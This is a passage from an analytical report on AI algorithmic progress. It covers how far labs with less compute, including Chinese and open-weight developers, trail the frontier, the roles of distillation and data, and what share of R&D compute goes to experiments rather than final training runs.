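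Scale dependence also makes the measured rate of progress depend on the baseline. A developer that adopts the Transformer and then only trains larger ones gets further ahead of the LSTM without inventing anything. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. The series improves by about 63 per cent a year compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary Transformers of the same period stays at about 2×. Some of what earlier studies counted as a steady flow of new ideas may therefore have been growth in compute.

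### How strong the evidence for scale dependence is

The main weakness is that the experiments were small. The final runs took three days on eight chips, the largest model had 29 million parameters, and the result for 2023 requires extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Small errors in the exponents therefore produce very large errors in the result. Raising or lowering the difference between the two exponents by a quarter, while keeping the measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, gave totals from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the total in every case. The LSTM might also do better with more tuning, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time doing the same for LSTMs.

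Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, reached a similar view, mainly by reviewing published results. They call a method compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps little, or even does harm, until a developer uses a lot of compute. They estimated gains of 20× to 50× for the Transformer and 7× to 11× for mixture-of-experts, and classed both as compute-dependent. They classed layer normalisation and rotary embeddings (a way of encoding word order) as compute-independent, and estimated gains of only about 1.7× for each.

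Their own experiments support this classification less well. They trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters and tried two compute-dependent changes to attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer relates words to one another. These changes reduced efficiency in the smaller model, to 0.67× and 0.52× of the baseline, and made little difference in the larger one, at 0.93× and 0.96×. The methods did better in the larger model, as predicted, but neither beat the baseline in either model. The combined gain from three supposedly compute-independent methods fell from 3.5× in the smaller model to 1.8× in the larger one. Results from two models so close in size are weak evidence about training runs a million times larger. Josephson (2025), one of Sanderson's co-authors, nevertheless put the compute-dependent share of the historical gain at perhaps 99 per cent in *How fast can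 algorithms advance capabilities?*. That figure is closer to a judgement than a measurement.

Gundlach and colleagues may also have understated scale dependence by counting mixture-of-experts as a fixed 2× gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which this gain grows with compute, though they disagree about its size. One estimates 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, since a model must sometimes succeed at a task before a developer can reward the success. No one has yet measured this as cleanly as researchers have measured scale dependence in pre-training.

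### Better data as the rival explanation

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better training data accounts for most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. His main example is Qwen3, a recent Chinese model whose design and training setup he considers practically identical to those of Meta's older Llama 2. Qwen3 performs far better, and Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and questions similar to benchmark tasks. On this view, some of the measured gain is specific to the skills that benchmarks test. Millidge relies on his own experience and offers no detailed evidence. He suggests testing the claim by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

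Byrnes also lists better data as a source of progress, and he roughly estimates the size of several sources in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the right settings for it, total less than 10×, or about 30 per cent a year. Tuning code to particular hardware also saves money, but those savings are limited because a chip can't be in use more than 100 per cent of the time. Byrnes thinks methods for handling long texts probably matter a great deal, though he could not put a number on them.

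Byrnes therefore doubts Amodei's figure, since 4× a year would compound to about 16,000× over seven years. He suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity it uses falls from 60 to 40 per cent, and its engineers bring it back to 60. The company might record a 1.5× improvement in algorithms, although an outsider has already counted the same gain as extra compute. Double counting is plausible, but Amodei has seen a leading laboratory's internal results, while Byrnes is judging from outside.

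Byrnes checked his breakdown against nanochat, a small model that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained for about $73. On a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, it matches GPT-2, which cost OpenAI roughly $43,000 to train in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from code tuned to the hardware and 8× from better data. Only the hardware figure comes from a measured trend, so the example shows that his account is possible but not that it is right. If the split is right, algorithms and data together improved efficiency 40-fold over seven years, or about 1.7× a year.

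Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran an experiment much like the one Millidge had proposed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published training recipe and one public dataset, and trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because prediction errors aren't fairly comparable between models trained on different text. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data gave a 12× gain, and switching between the same years' recipes gave 3.7×. Changing both gave 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, compared with the 44× predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

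These results are compatible with those of Gundlach and colleagues. Gundlach's team used a single dataset, so they could not measure gains from better data. Most of the gain they found came from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, whereas Patel and Han started from GPT-2, which was already a Transformer. Both teams found modest gains at small scale from later refinements to the Transformer.

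Better data may help the largest models less. Patel and Han note that a small model has limited capacity and benefits from carefully chosen text. A large model needs so much text that strict filtering would force it to repeat the same pages dozens of times, which gives worse results than training on a bigger, less selective dataset. They also think newer recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs workable, a benefit that small experiments cannot show as saved compute. They did not test the synthetic data and paid expert data that leading companies now use, so the contribution of data at the frontier could be smaller or larger than their twelvefold figure.

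### What a laboratory short of compute can gain

If every method saved the same factor of compute at every scale, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute could expect to reach the leader's present capability through better methods alone. This would take about two years if methods improved 3× a year, and one year if they improved 10×.

That expectation is unreliable because part of the measured rate of algorithmic progress came from developers training ever larger models. A laboratory whose compute stays fixed gets only the gains available at its scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress at 10¹⁶ FLOP may have been only about 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law would give in ten years of hardware improvement. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while compute keeps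 growing, so a developer with fixed compute eventually stops improving.

This dependence on scale hurts very small developers most. A training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP is about a ten-billionth of the largest ones, whereas a company with a tenth of the leader's compute works at a scale where the Transformer and DeepMind's correction already improve efficiency. DeepSeek built V3 around mixture-of-experts, which Sanderson and colleagues class as compute-dependent, even though export controls limited its access to advanced chips. Good methods may also need scale less than the past record implies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have developed methods that favour large training runs because their laboratories were scaling up. Researchers restricted to smaller clusters would have more reason to look for methods that work well there.

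If the data explanation is right, a laboratory with few chips has better prospects. Anyone can use the public datasets behind Patel and Han's twelvefold gain, and careful filtering seems to help small training runs most. But most of those datasets are selections from the same crawl of the web, so developers cannot keep improving them indefinitely. Leading companies also buy expensive data. Millidge put the revenue of two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, at about $1 billion each, most of it apparently from large AI laboratories. A laboratory that cannot afford such data can still train on a stronger model's answers, unless that model's developer stops it.

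## Whether a lab with a tenth of the compute can keep up

A laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute can expect to stay within a year of it if good methods spread quickly. The best Chinese and open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) have stayed at least that close, and were four to eight months behind the best American models in most measurements from 2026. Distillation probably accounts for part of this, because it makes the follower more efficient without helping the leader.

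### From a compute gap to a lag in months

If every new method reaches both laboratories at once, a gap in compute is an equal gap in effective compute, and the earlier formula for a lead gives the follower's lag. When the follower has 1/R of the leader's compute and the effective compute of both grows by a factor of g a year, the lag in years is:

lag = ln R / ln g

If compute grows 4× a year and methods improve 3× a year, g is 4 × 3 = 12. A lab with a tenth of the compute then trails by ln 10 / ln 12 = 0.93 years, or about 11 months. If methods improve 10× a year, which is Ho's best guess, g is 40 and the lag is about 7.5 months. The lag depends on the logarithm of R, so large changes in the compute gap affect it only moderately. With g at 12, the follower is eight months behind at a fivefold gap and 22 months behind at a hundredfold gap.

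A follower whose compute grows more slowly than the leader's falls further behind, but only gradually. Suppose the leader's compute grows 4× a year and the follower's 3×, while methods improve 3× for both. R then rises by a third each year, which adds ln(4/3) / ln 12 = 0.12 years, or about 1.4 months, to the lag. After five years, the follower would have about 1/42 of the leader's compute and would be about 18 months behind. (These lags count back to when the leader was where the follower is now, as most published measurements do. Counting forward to when the follower will match the leader's present model gives 12.6 months at the start instead of 11, because the follower grows more slowly.)

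The formula also assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, that growth is steady, and that both labs put the same share of their compute into training and release their models equally promptly. None of these assumptions is exactly true. Secrecy and scale-dependent methods both lengthen the lag.

### How far behind Chinese and open-weight models are

Epoch AI measures lags with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. In a comparison that includes models up to December 2025, it found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with lags ranging from four to 14 months.

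The newest ECI figure compares open-weight models with closed ones, but many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the two comparisons overlap. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag at four months, up from three in its previous estimate. This figure counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed one is significantly better, so a slightly weaker model can qualify. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. The gap in scores suggests a lag of about seven months, since open models were 8 points behind on average and, according to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Even seven months may be too short, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed laboratories do not always release their best models.

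CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, included private benchmarks when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Its method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

and CAISI chose the values of θ and δ that best fitted the results. V4 came out about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to report, it looked level with models only two months old. The gap was widest on tests that developers could not easily prepare for. V4 scored 44 per cent against 78 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a private test of translating software between programming languages, but 90 against 96 on a public set of science questions. CAISI has an obvious national interest in the result, but it committed to its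 benchmarks before it saw any scores.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, persuaded some observers that the gap had closed, but it trailed the best American models by a wide margin on harder tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at front-end coding, and Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes the policy analyst Ryan Fedasiuk as calling the six-to-eight-month lag outdated conventional wisdom. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, of which K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12. On the most difficult level of the FrontierMath benchmark, K3 got about 39 per cent, while some American models were close to 90, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms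 Fable 5 in frontend code*. In government tests described in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, against 28.5 for the best American models.

In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged K3 to be at least four months behind overall and probably six. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an earlier estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025.

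| Source | Who trails | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, on the ECI | Since 2023 | 7 months (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, on the ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, in The Decoder | Open models | Before K3 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mowshowitz | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | At least 4 months, probably 6 |

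The gap can look smaller as a percentage than as a time lag. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports, from Stanford's AI Index, a difference of 2.7 per cent between the top US and Chinese models, which could still amount to months of work.

Under the formula, a seven-month lag corresponds to a gap in effective compute of about fourfold if g is 12, and about ninefold if g is 40. The true gap in hardware was probably larger. Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI together. If g is about 12, something other than the general spread of methods must have narrowed the gap. If g is about 40, a tenfold gap would by itself produce a lag close to the one observed. The measured lags are not enough to determine which is right, because the rate of algorithmic progress is too uncertain.

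### Inventing, copying and distilling

Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) examines what labs can do about a tenfold compute gap. His main point is that an efficiency gain narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If a method triples everyone's efficiency, the leader still has ten times the follower's effective compute. If a gain multiplies only the follower's efficiency, by a factor s, the lag falls to ln(R/s) / ln g. Ho asks whether the follower can get such a one-sided gain by inventing better methods, copying the leader's methods, or training on the outputs of the leader's models.

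Invention is the only one of these that could take a follower past the leader. A lab short of chips has good reason to try risky methods that might save a lot of compute, while a leader loses more if they fail because its training runs are much larger. DeepSeek, for instance, developed a form of attention that needs less memory and a reinforcement learning procedure that takes less compute. But testing ideas also takes compute, and methods whose benefits grow with scale are most useful to the labs that train the largest models. The leaders can also pay more for talent. Ho puts junior researchers' pay at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a roughly twofold difference after adjusting for living costs.

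Ho also points out that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI. This suggests that compute helps labs innovate, but he concedes that those discoveries may not have required much of it. The same companies could also hire the researchers they wanted, so their record doesn't separate the effect of compute from that of staff. He concludes that labs with less compute are unlikely to innovate much faster than their rivals and may well innovate more slowly.

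Copying is easier, and sometimes very quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. The team knew little more than the outline of the design. Its program scored 80 per cent on a measure of structural accuracy, against 90 for the original, and used perhaps half the compute. Much of the help seems to come from knowing that something is possible, because other laboratories then know where to put their effort.

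Ho nevertheless doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold gap. Even a laboratory that learned every detail of a new model on its release day would have to train its own, which might take three months. With g at 12, the leader's effective compute grows 1.9-fold in that time. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying has evidently not freed them from doing their own research. Large laboratories can copy too. They read the academic literature and can study open models in detail, and researchers move in both directions between richer and poorer laboratories.

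Distillation favours the follower most, since the leader has already trained the model whose answers the follower collects. The evidence on how much compute it saves is patchy. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on R1's outputs, and these needed several orders of magnitude less pre-training compute to reach the same score on MATH, a set of competition problems. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the saving was only several-fold. Broader comparisons also suggest several-fold savings. Olmo 3, an open model built partly by distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, though other improvements contributed. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 per cent of the time.

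The data for distillation is fairly cheap to collect. R1's smaller versions needed about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). According to Just Security, Anthropic said that three Chinese laboratories had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Ho estimates that MiniMax's share alone could have yielded 100 billion tokens. CyberScoop reports that American security agencies describe distillation as "the core" of the Chinese companies' development strategy, but we can't infer how much a company gains from how much it distils.

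Distillation also has limits. Very small models lose much of the teacher's ability. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 per cent, its 32-billion-parameter student 72.6 and its 1.5-billion-parameter student only 28.9. Distilled models may do well on the benchmarks their developers targeted and worse elsewhere, particularly on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge. A laboratory that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task probably still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning. Leaders can also limit distillation by keeping their best models to themselves or selling them only to selected customers. The Shanghai Jiao Tong University team that trained an Alibaba model on o1's answers warned that heavy reliance on distillation could stifle original work, according to AsiaOne.

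Ho weakly guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap several-fold but doesn't close it. Under the formula, a 3× gain for the smaller lab alone would cut the 11-month lag to about six months, and a 5× gain to about three. The formula is less reliable for larger gains, because the student model can't start training until the teacher model is available, and training then takes time. Ho concludes overall that compute-poor labs probably can't compete at the frontier, but he doesn't rule it out, especially if there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

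### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months later, on 20 January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Its figure for o1, 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is what Ho calls a "speculative guesstimate", and it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute to teach it to reason. If these figures are right, DeepSeek came close to matching o1 with a tenth of the compute, though the ratio is no more reliable than the guess about o1.

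R1 did not quite match the full version of o1, which came out in December 2024. It scored about 139 on the ECI, between o1-mini at 137 and o1 at 143. Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning model clearly passed o1 with a score of about 145, but it came out in July 2025, seven months after o1. On this index, China's lag in matching o1 looks similar to its average lag since 2023.

Reasoning also took unusually little compute to copy at that point. R1 started from V3, DeepSeek's general model from December 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that training V3 took about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By these estimates, only about a sixth of R1's total compute went into turning V3 into a reasoning model. Any laboratory with a good base model had enough compute to do the same, and several produced reasoning models within months of o1. Ho heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI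 announced it. DeepSeek did not stay as close afterwards. Its V3.2, from December 2025, still scored slightly below o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released in April.

DeepSeek became famous for the claim that V3 cost only $5.6 million to train. Josephson reports that V3's final training run took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, a weaker version of the H100, so the figure works out at $2 per chip-hour. The $5.6 million covers only the rental of chips for that run and leaves out earlier experiments, failed runs, salaries and the later work that produced R1. Experiments may have cost far more than the final run, as they do at MiniMax and Zhipu.

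V3 was still efficient by the standards of the time. Meta used 30.84 million GPU hours for the final run of Llama 3.1 405B, about 11 times as many, and on more powerful H100s. But *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the FBI and two other American agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models. The agencies also claimed that this had let DeepSeek understate the cost of V3. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. If the agencies are right, American labs paid for some of V3's abilities, but it's unclear how much.

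### Whether scarcity makes laboratories more efficient

Some analysts think Chinese laboratories have kept up because they were short of chips. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, told Osmonbekov that having less compute led them to find a form of attention that needs about a tenth of the calculations, while American laboratories at first used more chips. The reduction matters because the computation required for attention rises steeply with the length of the text. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, makes a similar claim for GLM-5.4, which it released in November 2026. It says a new design lets the model, which has 750 billion parameters, perform like one with two to three trillion.

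Chinese models are cheap to use, but much of the saving probably comes from choosing a less capable model, and American companies sell those too. Ameya Kanitkar, a co-founder of the measurement company Larridin, said that Chinese models handle about three-quarters of the engineering tasks his company tracks "reasonably well", at a fifth of the cost of American ones. The American models in that comparison are more capable. When CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, V4 Pro had a fairly modest cost advantage. It was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more.

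Even where scarcity leads to better methods, the advantage may not last. Chinese developers publish many of their models and methods, so the leaders can adopt a more efficient form of attention and use it with ten times the compute. By Ho's test, the follower benefits only until the leader copies the idea. Scarcity would have to keep leading to better methods faster than richer labs could adopt them, and there is little sign of that in the ECI record since 2023.

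Events in late 2026 suggest that Chinese developers' own efficiency was only part of how they kept up. American companies had made distillation harder, and the US government had restricted the use of American chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a much larger model than GLM-5.4, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. The chip restrictions could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing power entirely. If each release still came as close to the frontier as before, doubling the interval would add about three months to Moonshot's average lag. These accounts come from anonymous sources, and one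 late model is weak evidence.

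## What labs buy with experiment compute

AI developers use most of their research and development (R&D) compute for purposes other than the final training runs of released models. Some of it generates training data or trains models that are never released, and much of the rest goes to experiments. These experiments help developers decide which methods are worth including in a training run that may cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

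### From an idea to the final run

To test a new method, researchers usually start by training one small model with the change and one without it, then comparing their errors. Most ideas fail at this stage, when testing takes little compute. If the change helps, the researchers repeat the comparison on a series of larger models to see whether the gain holds. A gain that shrinks with each step may become a loss at full size. Researchers then do what Epoch AI calls derisking runs, which prepare for the final run and can reveal methods that work separately but interfere with each other. The final run uses the methods that pass these tests.

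The largest trials use most of the experiment compute. Suppose the final run will take 10²⁶ FLOP, and researchers test a method at 10²¹, 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP. The whole series takes about 1.1 per cent of the final run's compute, and the last trial alone uses nine-tenths of that. Taking a hundred ideas through all four steps would use more compute than the final run. Stopping each series one step earlier would save 90 per cent of the experiment compute, but the researchers would then have to guess how the method behaves at a thousand times the largest scale they had tried. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, notes that developers may not be able to measure accurately how a pre-training method affects a frontier model until they have spent millions of dollars on compute.

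Small trials can miss errors that appear at larger scales, as happened with OpenAI's 2020 rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. The rule looked right at the scale where OpenAI fitted it. Under this rule, the best model size grew roughly as C^0.73, where C is training compute. DeepMind's 2022 correction put the exponent at about 0.5. With a thousand times more compute, the best model would be about 155 times as large under the old rule and about 32 times as large under the new one.

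To find the best model size for a given compute budget, DeepMind had to train models at many scales. In one approach, it fixed a budget, trained models of several sizes within it, and noted which size had the lowest error. It then repeated this with larger budgets to see how the best size changed. DeepMind trained more than 400 models in all, the largest with over 16 billion parameters. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* estimates that these experiments used 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, about 2,600 times as much as the experiments in the original Transformer paper.

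Many other methods needed far less compute. The same study, by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, covers 36 pre-training methods used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight H100s. The Transformer's inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight older chips, and academic researchers produced seven of the 36 methods. Some methods also take little compute to check because they do the same mathematics faster, so researchers need not train a full model to confirm that the results are as good.

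Barnett counted only the experiments reported in each method's original paper, which leaves out failed ideas and most later tests at scale. Among methods that took more than negligible compute to develop, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year. By Barnett's figures, even DeepSeek, known for its frugality, used about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP on the five successful methods it developed itself for V3, roughly a sixth of the compute for training V3.

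### Where the money goes

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The total comes from figures that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter. OpenAI listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, but the $1 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, so it counted $2 billion for research.

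The largest final run was for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI assumed that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low ends of these ranges give a cost of about $130 million, and the high ends give about $1.2 billion. Even the higher figure would leave roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's R&D compute for other work, so the main finding does not depend on GPT-4.5's exact cost.

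MiniMax and Z.ai provided a way to check whether OpenAI was unusual, because both disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared those totals with the estimated cost of training the models that each company released. They allowed a delay of one quarter between spending and release, and converted training compute into dollars with this formula:

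cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak rate that a training run achieves. An H800 chip has a peak rate of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP at 25 per cent utilisation takes about 1.1 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $2.2 million.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
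|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Final runs' share of spending is least certain for MiniMax, because it depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models the share falls to 12.2 per cent, but this is too low because the total still includes research on them. Z.ai's total covers only computing services bought from other companies, so its true share may be below 12.3 per cent. All three figures measure spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably make up a larger share of the calculations than of the spending.

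Newer figures show R&D compute growing quickly but do not separate experiments from final runs. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on all compute. Most of that went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). The third-quarter bill was nearly $10 billion, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about threefold a year, and Epoch AI reports that the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute for all uses in 2026.

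### More trials for the leader, fewer failures for the follower

OpenAI had about $4.5 billion of R&D compute to spend outside final training runs, compared with roughly $190 million for Z.ai and $110 million for MiniMax. If a useful experiment cost the same at each lab, OpenAI could have run about 24 times as many as Z.ai and 41 times as many as MiniMax.

This overstates the advantage if trials have to grow with the final runs they inform. Suppose a trial is informative only if it costs at least 1 per cent of what the company spends on final runs in a year. If all the other R&D compute went to such trials, OpenAI could afford about 940 of them, Z.ai about 710 and MiniMax about 340. OpenAI would then test at most three times as many ideas as either rival, and most of its extra money would pay for larger trials. The real advantage probably lies between these extremes, because a large laboratory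 can screen ideas on small models at very little cost and save its large trials for the best ones. Only the large laboratory can test methods directly at its own scale, where some of them save the most compute.

A follower has a different advantage, since it can skip the trials that failed. If OpenAI's recipes had been public, a rival could in principle have reproduced its 2024 models for about a tenth of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute. Followers should therefore use a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs than leaders do. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, fits this prediction, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies, with wide error bars on each.

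A company that knows a method worked elsewhere still has to find the settings that suit its own data and chips, and MiniMax and Z.ai also develop their own methods and products. Some of their R&D compute may also go to synthetic data, which a follower needs even if it doesn't have to search for new ideas. Failed trials therefore cannot account for all of the 77 and 88 per cent that they spend outside final runs, and copying would not eliminate that spending.

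### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

Experiments can also limit a lab that has plenty of chips for the final training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that this happened to OpenAI with GPT-5, released in August 2025. OpenAI had increased training compute around a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT, but GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5.

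The change began with the methods behind reasoning models. Until around September 2024, most developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. With the new reinforcement learning methods, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. A developer could also cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that costs $20 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train with the new methods could match an older one that cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. The saving is uncertain and depends on the benchmark.

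OpenAI could make a better model than GPT-4.5 with less compute by scaling up post-training on a smaller model, but it could also have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. That would have taken many more experiments, each slower and more expensive than on a small model, because a larger model costs more to run on each attempt at a task. OpenAI would also have needed more high-quality tasks, which take time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding, and many people had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI probably scaled up post-training on the smaller model as far as its time, data and experiment compute allowed.

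GPT-5 probably cost more to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, since OpenAI's R&D compute spending was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI inferred all this from outside the company, and OpenAI may also have wanted a smaller model because it would be cheaper to serve, though it could have got that benefit by distilling a larger one. If Epoch AI is right, OpenAI was limited in 2025 by how quickly it could learn to use a large run well, and a bigger cluster would have helped mainly by speeding up the experiments.

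### What researchers can find with eight chips

The best public evidence that discovery can be cheap comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s. The model must reach a fixed prediction error on a fixed collection of web text, and in the main track it has about 124 million parameters. METR (2026) analysed the contest's 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026. These records, set by 36 contributors, cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. At $2 per chip-hour, a single run cost about $12 at the start and about 40 cents by the end.

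The contest's most important product is Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training. It appeared in the third record, and the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai later used it to train two much larger models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. So a contest open to anyone who could rent eight chips produced an idea worth using near the frontier.

Most of the 31-fold speedup, however, came from existing ideas. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to methods that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0 to methods they adapted and only 1.6 to methods they invented. The first 20 records came mostly from catching up with published research, and Muon was the only invention behind any of them. About a third of the later records came from inventions.

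Finding the ideas also cost much more than 40 cents. For its July study, METR interviewed two prolific contributors and estimated that each 1 per cent speedup took about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. Most of that time went into ideas that failed, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. When METR had AI agents look for improvements, experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most attempts, though METR thinks its set-up was wasteful. In a related contest that allows changes mainly to the weight-adjustment procedure, Prime Intellect let two AI agents search for two weeks. They made about 10,000 runs and used some 14,000 hours on H200 chips, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). The better agent cut the number of training steps from 2,990 to 2,930, or 2 per cent. A small company can still afford such a search,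 but it costs far more than a single trial because most trials fail.

Whether the gains hold in larger models is less clear. Gundlach reports in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* that the speedrun's methods helped almost as much in a model with 1.5 billion parameters as in the small one. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, does not expect some of them to work in larger models. Some may be settings that happen to suit one model size, such as a particular schedule for how fast the weights change. Unlike the Transformer, none of the contest's methods clearly becomes more valuable with scale. Gundlach estimates that progress on models like these, with the data held fixed, has cut the FLOP needed by about 1.6× a year since 2019, well below most estimates for the frontier.

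A model with 1.5 billion parameters is tiny by current standards, so Muon's adoption is stronger evidence than these tests that a discovery made with little compute can work in large models. The speedrun alone could not have shown this, because somebody had to train large models with Muon to find out, and the companies that did so had far more than eight chips. Small groups can therefore contribute good ideas, but labs with a lot of compute are better placed to learn which ones work in frontier models.

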